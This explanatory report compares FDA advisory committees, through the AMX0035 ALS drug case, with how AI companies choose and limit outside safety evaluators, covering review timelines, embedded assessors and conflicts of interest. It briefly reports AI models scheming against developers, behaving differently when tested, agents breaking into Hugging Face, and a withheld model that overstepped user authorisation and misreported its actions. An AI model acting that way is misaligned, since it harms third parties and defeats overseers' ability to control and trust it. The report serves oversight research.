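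| Liana Apostolova | Neurologist | No | Yes | Severity of ALS and reassuring new evidence |
| Robert Alexander | Alzheimer's researcher | No | Yes | More evidence of longer survival |
| Thomas Montine | Pathologist and chair | No | Yes | The FDA's account of the standard, unmet need and testimony |
| Caleb Alexander | Epidemiologist | No | No | A single flawed trial, with another under way |
| Kenneth Fischbeck | Neurologist | No | No | Analyses chosen after the trial had ended |

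The lay members' votes changed neither result. Without them, the committee would have rejected the drug by six to two in March and backed it by six to two in September.

The FDA approved the drug, as Relyvrio, about three weeks later. In its summary, quoted by Fortune (2022), the agency acknowledged more uncertainty than usual about whether the drug worked, but called this acceptable because ALS is deadly and patients had few alternatives. By late 2023 about 3,900 Americans were taking it, at a list price of about $158,000 for the first year, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication.

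In the PHOENIX trial, which had 664 participants, the drug then did no better than a placebo (Storey, 2024, *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option*). On 4 April 2024, Amylyx closed the drug to new patients and offered it free to those who wanted to continue (Amylyx, 2024). Amylyx planned to stop marketing the drug on 31 October 2024, and the FDA asked the company that day to request formal withdrawal of the approval (FDA, 2025). Caleb Alexander had warned the committee that the FDA was understating how hard it is to force a drug off the market, but because Amylyx cooperated, the FDA did not need to compel a withdrawal.

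### Whether patients weigh risk differently

The March vote is consistent with the idea that patients and consumers are more willing to accept an uncertain drug, but it is weak evidence. Both lay members were among the four who voted yes, which would happen 13 percent of the time if the yes votes were distributed at random among the ten members. Jones, the consumer representative, said she wanted "the consumer voice" heard, but did not mention the trial when she explained her vote. She did not vote with the greater caution that a consumer organisation might have brought.

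Weston's reasons are better evidence than his vote. In March he argued that people with ALS should be free to decide, and that approval was better than having desperate patients mix the two ingredients at home. In September he agreed that the data could be better and said he was disappointed not to see stronger confirmation, but he thought the drug was safe and might help. He added that some patients had no access to a specialist ALS clinic, and that many clinics could not afford to run a programme supplying experimental drugs. Few of the experts would have known as much about what patients would do if the FDA rejected the drug.

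People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about approval. Let p be the chance that a drug works. Approval makes sense if p times the harm of delaying a useful drug is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of approving a useless one. Someone who thinks delaying a useful drug is four times as harmful as approving a useless one should favour approval once p passes 20 percent, while someone who thinks the two harms are equal should wait until p passes 50 percent.

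People with ALS have good reason to want to avoid delay, since many would die before PHOENIX finished. Caleb Alexander accepted that many patients would take the risk, but he voted no because he thought the law required stronger evidence regardless. Fischbeck argued in March that approving a drug of uncertain benefit could hinder development of one that worked, which would harm future patients. Weston could speak for people living with ALS now, but no member represented those future patients or the people who would pay for the drug. The consumer representative, who was absent in September, might have raised their interests, although Dunn told members that the FDA doesn't consider cost.

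The PHOENIX trial showed that Amylyx's ALS drug did not work, but it could not settle how much risk the FDA should have accepted in 2022. The ALS Association, a patient organisation, still defends its campaign for early approval. It was not neutral, since it had invested $2.2 million in Amylyx's early research and stood to recoup $3.3 million from sales, according to Associated Press' *ALS drug wins FDA approval despite questionable data* (2022).

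### Whether emotion displaced evidence

At the first ALS meeting, the public hearing had 26 presentations and several of the eight experts called the testimony moving, but six still voted no. The meeting is a good counterexample for critics of patient involvement who worry that a committee will find it hard to turn down a drug after hearing from dying people.

Four of those six had changed their minds by September. Testimony alone is unlikely to explain this, because the committee heard plenty of it both times. The data, the question, the discussion before the vote and the company's promise had also changed between the meetings. But Montine mentioned the "moving testimony of patients and families" among his reasons, and Apostolova described a struggle between "scientific scrutiny and clinical compassion". Emotion may well have played some part, and people don't always know why they changed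 their minds.

The FDA's officials seem to have had more influence. Montine said the reviews by Dunn and Buracchio had been especially helpful, and Traynor cited the promise Dunn had obtained from the company. The new data were a weaker reason to switch votes. During the discussion, Montine doubted that the committee was much further along than in March, and Follmann thought the evidence was fairly similar. The ALS Association itself gave some of the credit to a question that better reflected "the reality of ALS". It looks as though the FDA openly invited the committee to accept weaker evidence, and most of the experts agreed to do so.

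Weston reinforced that invitation by asking the committee to give equal attention to the lack of treatments, which Montine called "great advice". But the FDA had already written the same point into its question, and the industry representative made it at greater length. The committee might well have voted the same way without a patient member.

Patients may have had more influence on the agency in an earlier case, although they did not persuade most of its advisers. An advocacy group brought hundreds of people to a meeting on eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the committee voted seven to three against the drug, but the head of the FDA's drug centre overrode the objections and the agency approved it. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, protested that the agency should not base approvals on "anecdotal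 testimony that is not corroborated by data".

In September, the FDA could have asked the committee to vote on two questions about AMX0035: whether the trials provided substantial evidence that it worked, and whether people with ALS should have access to it while PHOENIX continued. Weston's experience was most relevant to the second. Separate votes would have shown whether the four experts who changed their votes had become convinced that the drug worked or had decided to accept more doubt.

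## How AI companies choose outside experts before a release

The outside reviewers whom AI companies choose cannot stop a release. Most reviews whose length has been published lasted between a few days and three weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping that promise. Neither company's programme reserves a place for users, consumer advocates or people whom AI has harmed.

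### Forms of outside advice

AI companies ask outsiders for several kinds of help, which differ mainly in how much the outsiders see.

| Form | Who picks the people | What they see | Duty to reply to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-matter experts | The company | The model, sometimes without its safety limits | None |
| Contracted evaluators | The company | Early versions of the model and some internal test results | None |
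| Reviewers of methods or reports | The company | Internal documents, and sometimes staff | None, but OpenAI has given reasons voluntarily |
| Embedded assessors | The company picks the organisation and may vet its staff | Internal systems, as far as the company allows | None on the findings; at OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access to a board committee |
| Advisory councils | The company | Whatever the company chooses to share | None |
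| Board safety committee | The board | Management's account of the model's safety | Not needed, since OpenAI's committee can delay a release itself |

The lightest form of consultation is to have specialists test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invited experts to try their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts used a version that answers even harmful requests and filled in surveys about how much practical help it gave. OpenAI included their answers in its assessment before releasing the two products. These specialists are a little like the temporary experts the FDA brings in for a single meeting, but they have no vote and no public session.

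Contracted evaluators run their own tests. They include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. OpenAI has given such evaluators early versions of its models, some of its own test results and sometimes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering. The evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish.

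Sometimes a company asks outsiders to check its methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them with further training. Few outside organisations could have repeated the expensive experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers. It changed the experiment in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Daval and Kesselheim found that FDA committees don't routinely get this kind of response. But OpenAI gave it voluntarily, so reviewers would have no grounds for complaint if the company ignored their advice next time.

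Standing councils have a poor record. In 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an advisory council on AI ethics, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. As in the vaccine committee case, the dispute was about who belonged on the panel, but Google had no legal duty to balance the membership.

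OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight researchers and health specialists. OpenAI says the council and a separate network of physicians "help guide" its work on mental health and users' well-being. That description doesn't give the council a vote on releases or a right to a written answer. Unlike the FDA, which must publish its committees' advice, OpenAI doesn't have to publish the council's. Outsiders therefore depend on the company, or a member willing to speak publicly, to learn what the council recommended and whether OpenAI followed it.

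OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so they are more like decision-makers than outside advisers. No outside group has a say in choosing them.

### How long reviewers get

Published review times are scattered across evaluators' own write-ups and system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected and quoted them for models released up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand.

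| Model | Released | Reviewer | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
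| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Some of these figures overstate how much time reviewers had. SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April, included a weekend, so it had at most six working days to cover two versions of the model. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Many other models had outside reviews whose length was not published, so the list may not be typical.

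Two documents suggest a longer minimum for reviews. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the reviews in the table lasted that long.

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had reported a serious problem on 1 August, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or change its plans.

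Earlier models seem to have had longer preparation. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Outside testers had early versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. The comparison is loose because these figures cover a whole testing programme, while those for later models cover a single organisation's work.

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a reviewer running out of time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, received one version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the experiments it wanted and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

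METR had about as long with GPT-5 as FDA committee members have with their briefing papers. Those members are reading an analysis by agency staff who have had the company's data for months, whereas an AI evaluator has to produce the analysis in that time. Deadlines in drug review put pressure on the company, which can't sell a new drug until the FDA has decided and so has a strong incentive to give reviewers what they need. In AI, the pressure falls on the evaluators, because the company can release its model on the planned date whether or not they have finished.

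Pre-release reviews continued in 2026. According to Apollo's list of *Scheming research*, it examined early versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose system card appeared in July. But by then, some evaluators had begun to argue that reviewing a model just before release is too late.

### Reviews that don't wait for a release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for starting external testing earlier. AI companies use their models internally, often long before selling them, and a model could do serious damage in that time. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, which testing the model alone cannot check. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

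The main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Before approval, an experimental drug mostly endangers volunteers who have agreed to take it, but an unreleased AI model can harm an organisation that never agreed to the risk. A panel like the FDA's, meeting once shortly before a product goes on sale, would therefore miss part of the risk and leave out some of the people with a claim to be heard.

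METR conducted a review that was not tied to a model release for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The companies approved what METR could disclose.

METR has also reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its own models. Its access has varied a great deal:

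- For a 2025 pilot, METR saw internal materials, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.
- For a report from February 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.
- For the misalignment section of the August 2026 report, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight".

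An FDA committee member can expect roughly the same kind of briefing at every meeting because the rules are written down, whereas METR's access depended on what it could agree with Anthropic each time.

### The September 2026 pledges

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay. He wanted every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its model training and its finished products. Anthropic would do this at once, without waiting for its competitors.

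Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. OpenAI was responsible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack had alarmed many people in the field.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government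 funding would be better.

Four days later OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company named four areas of work and seven principles. The first area is the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. It expects several organisations to examine different parts, according to their expertise.

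OpenAI has written the questions that it wants assessors to answer, much as FDA staff write the questions for a committee. Unlike the FDA, though, OpenAI is selling the product under review. A company could direct assessors towards the risks it handles well. An assessor that looked only at its own part of the assessment might also never notice a gap between two parts.

### METR's team at Anthropic

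On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and was given company equipment and a workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), said they can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team can.

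According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators who can tell the public what they concluded. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

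METR published its first results three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR state its main conclusions about risk.

On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evaluators had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. This access seems to have been worthwhile, because a reader of the public report could hardly have made that criticism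 with the same authority.

Critics doubt that embedding outside evaluators in an AI company amounts to oversight. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who may work inside the banks they watch. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The objection is correct about authority. A bank can't dismiss a supervisor whose findings it dislikes, because the supervisor works for a public body. Anthropic could dismiss METR's evaluators, although the public would probably notice and the company would have to explain itself.

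In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Six people with good access can learn a great deal about one subject at a time, but they can't follow every decision in a company that is training and using several models at once.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four technical research organisations, each with its own terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

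| Assessor | Team or period | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs |
| Goodfire | | The internal workings of models |

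Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Apollo's team will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI will let the team speak to researchers who can provide background, but has approved only some employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

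That rule could matter more than any restriction on files. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a bad test result is unlikely to say so if the assessor must first inform the company. An FDA committee member has no right to interview the sponsor's staff either, but the FDA can inspect a drug company's sites and records itself, and no agency does the same for AI companies.

METR's first assessment covers only one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample versions of the model from different points, and see the records of the model's misbehaviour. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

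Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site at OpenAI and review the tests that the company uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

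OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. But Transluce will publish what it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full findings. This recourse is modest, but members of FDA committees have nothing like it. It covers the terms of the work and does not extend to what OpenAI does with the findings.

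Goodfire's role is harder to classify. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models and help monitor and correct training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a specialist who helps a company build something isn't well placed to judge it for the public.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

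Altman promised "employee-like access", but the November agreements provide much less. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx said employee interviews "help you find your blind spots".

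OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who weren't approved in advance, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

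The lack of standards justifies starting cautiously, but it does not adequately explain the gap between the pledge and the programme, because there were also no standards when Altman made the pledge in September. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and its employees' private messages, and those would apply to any company.

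How much the restrictions matter depends on the assessors' job. Transluce probably doesn't need to read the whole company's messages to judge whether one set of tests detects deception. But Amodei proposed evaluators who would verify that a company keeps its commitments and report incidents. For that job, most of the value of being inside the company comes from the freedom to move around and overhear things, because an assessor who can see only one training run is unlikely to discover a broken commitment elsewhere.

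Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when it didn't have to choose any. He also notes that it presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He calls this a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to something better. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

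### Users and affected people

The companies choose evaluators for technical skill, and none of these programmes gives a seat to people because they use AI or because AI has harmed them. Anthropic's first criterion is expertise in assessing advanced models, and its second is independence. A parent whose child came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot would not qualify, and neither would most consumer organisations.

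Of the evaluators, Accenture is the closest to a user, and Anthropic values Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI. Large companies do use these models, but they already have lawyers and purchasing power, and their interests can conflict with those of the people they use AI on. For example, a bank may want a model that handles complaints cheaply when its customers want their complaints resolved.

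Hugging Face would be a more interesting choice, because it is a technology company with AI policy specialists and OpenAI's agents attacked it. If its talks with Anthropic succeed, it will help to evaluate another AI company. According to EconoTimes, its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. So even here the argument for including it rests on technical competence, and its experience of the attack is at most a bonus.

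Physicians and psychologists on OpenAI's advisory groups may know a lot about vulnerable users and can report what their patients go through, as doctors on an FDA committee can. OpenAI also mentions "collective alignment" projects, which ask members of the public how models should behave. These projects don't let participants question the company's evidence or tell the public if the company ignored them.

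Lack of training is a fair objection to making users embedded assessors, who would have to examine training records and chains of thought, but it is a weaker objection to giving them any part in the review. A safety case has to conclude that the company is managing the risks "adequately" and state how much risk remains. Technical assessors can check the estimate of the remaining risk, but whether people outside the company should have to live with that risk is a value judgement, like those that FDA panels face.

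Companies could divide the work, as NICE does in Britain. Assessors with extensive access could report on whether the evidence is sound, and a separate panel that includes users and affected people could advise on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lay panel would need a readable account of the evidence but would not need to work inside the company. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already depends on evaluators being able to turn confidential material into conclusions that outsiders can use.

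### Power to delay a release

In late September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model because it had not met the company's safety threshold. The concerns included whether the model did only what a user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail.

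The case shows that an AI company will sometimes stop a release without being ordered to. But OpenAI set the threshold and decided what to do when the model missed it, so it could instead have lowered the threshold or released the model with a warning. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process" and called for independent oversight.

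Outside evaluators have no formal means of delaying a release. Apollo Research's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 didn't delay that model, and nothing in the published terms of the embedded programmes lets an assessor hold up a release. FDA advisory committees can't block a drug either, but they advise an agency that can. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the embedded programmes "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

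Evaluators have some influence through publicity. According to NPR, METR's November assessment of Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that help to build their successors. Publicity works best when an evaluator finds something alarming and can describe it in terms that journalists and politicians understand. It is little help in a dispute over whether a model needs three more weeks of tests, because the company may release the model before the public hears about the dispute.

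Transluce's access to the Safety and Security Committee could have a more direct effect, since that committee can delay a release. An assessor can take a serious finding to the committee without going through the managers responsible for the launch, though the committee could still decide not to act.

Amodei's proposals go further than either company's programme. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants a law requiring qualified third parties to test advanced models, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw those that pose an unacceptable risk. He bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

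## Whether outside AI reviewers are independent of the companies

Amodei's proposed law would rely on qualified third parties, but today's outside reviewers are only partly independent of the AI companies they assess. The companies choose them, can remove evidence from their reports and can decline to invite them back. Some reviewers also take the companies' money, although METR took none for its largest review of Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has published a standard that bars companies from controlling their evaluators. But the standard's checklist has no question that would reveal whether an evaluator was negotiating for a job at the company.

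### Five questions about independence

Anyone deciding how far to trust an outside review can ask:

- Who selected the reviewer? A company can pick an organisation it expects to be gentle without ever asking for a favourable report.
- Who pays? Money matters most if the reviewer could not survive without it, or if the amount depends on the findings.
- Where have the reviewers worked, and where do they hope to work next? Former employees may feel loyal to a company, and future ones have a reason to please it.
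- Who decides what the reviewer can publish? A company that cannot change the conclusions may still be able to remove the evidence for them.
- What happens after a bad report? The company may keep its promises for the current review and then shut the reviewer out of the next one.

METR is independent of AI companies in some ways but not in others. It took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally charge for, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. It depends on these companies even when they pay it nothing, because without access to unreleased models it would have much less to evaluate.

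Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff are also to consider how their ties would look to outsiders, and whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if every tie were published in full. The FDA applies a similar test to its committee members. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes METR's policy in an essay arguing that much of the field would fail it (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

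### The evaluators' own standard

The forum has twelve member organisations. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that evaluators complete for each piece of work. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Four of its provisions bear directly on independence:

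- Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", meaning the company under review, did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- Section 2.4(3) requires disclosure of any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- Section 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors.

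A company that picks its evaluator, pays it a normal fee and decides each year whether to renew the contract has plenty of influence over it, but probably not control. Section 2.4 is about disclosure, so an evaluator could declare a serious conflict and still comply. Under AEF-1, evaluators report their own conflicts and readers have to judge how much they matter, whereas FDA staff can exclude a panel member or ask for a waiver.

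### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In his first essay, published on 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman described a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, an AI standards group, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman charted these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report any mistakes.

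People involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a list of what he considers loopholes, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). His criticisms are mostly right about the checklist, but some understate the general duty in Section 2.4.

The checklist question covers only people who hold both jobs at once. The answer can truthfully be no for someone who left the company last month or has an offer to join it next month. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR had answered no. He also found a former OpenAI employee on the METR team that assessed OpenAI and three other companies in early 2026, and a former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o.

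All three ties arguably fall under the general duty to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though the checklist has no question about them. METR deserves credit for this, but disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a future employer. Federal law treats an FDA committee member who is negotiating for a job with the sponsor as sharing the sponsor's financial interest, so the member would need a waiver to take part.

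The other two cases are more ordinary. Many people who know how to test an advanced model learned to do it at an AI company. Barring them all would leave few reviewers, so a time limit would be more practical. The FDA's appearance rule covers the previous year, while the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could add a question about jobs, consulting and offers within a stated period.

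Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then starts an organisation that evaluates it. AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant, but no question on its checklist would reveal the sister's shares. The criminal law that covers FDA panel members doesn't automatically count a sibling's shares either. The FDA's appearance rule is broader and includes relatives with whom the member has a close personal relationship.

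Friendships may matter more than shareholdings in such a small field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Citing this disclosure, Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR could reply that many organisations would not have disclosed these ties. It could still keep the people with the closest ties off a particular review.

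Bak-Coleman is right that Section 2.2 mentions only the company under review, so a competitor such as OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. His real example is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors, but nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls it. Bak-Coleman also describes a sensible rule for such cases, used by two American heart associations. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to a competitor can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected.

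None of the four provisions specifically covers a donor who owns part of an AI company. The general duty in Section 2.4 might cover one, if the evaluator knew about the stake and thought it relevant. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This stops the donors from profiting personally. But the charity has more to give away if the AI company does well, so the evaluators it funds still have an indirect interest in the company's success.

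It is harder to say whether such money would make evaluators more or less critical. Many of these donors support evaluators because they fear AI, and a donor with shares in one company might welcome harsh reports on its rivals. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies backed the charities that funded their environmental inspectors. The comparison is a little unfair, since these charities belong to investors in AI companies rather than to the companies themselves. Still, an evaluator could easily publish its main donors and their known stakes in AI companies so that readers could judge for themselves.

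Bak-Coleman's evidence shows connections, but he has not identified a report that an evaluator softened for a friend, donor or future employer. His main concern is whether the public has grounds to trust the field, so the connections matter even if nobody acts on them. In October, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported the same doubts about the field's independence to a general audience, along with questions about the state of its science.

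### The September 2026 letter

On 18 September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI. The letter asks every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators on five conditions:

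1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company should not own or govern them or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. A company should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and the company should redact their reports only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
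4. A company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The letter is stricter than the quoted parts of AEF-1 on commercial ties. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the same day. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition because the two companies have had a partnership since December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture can more easily pass that test because even $200 million a year would be a tiny part of its revenue.

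A large firm's size does not protect its independence much, though. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million for auditing and consulting. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled Enron, and they approved misleading financial statements. The Accenture staff who evaluate Anthropic may likewise care more about this one client than its share of Accenture's revenue suggests.

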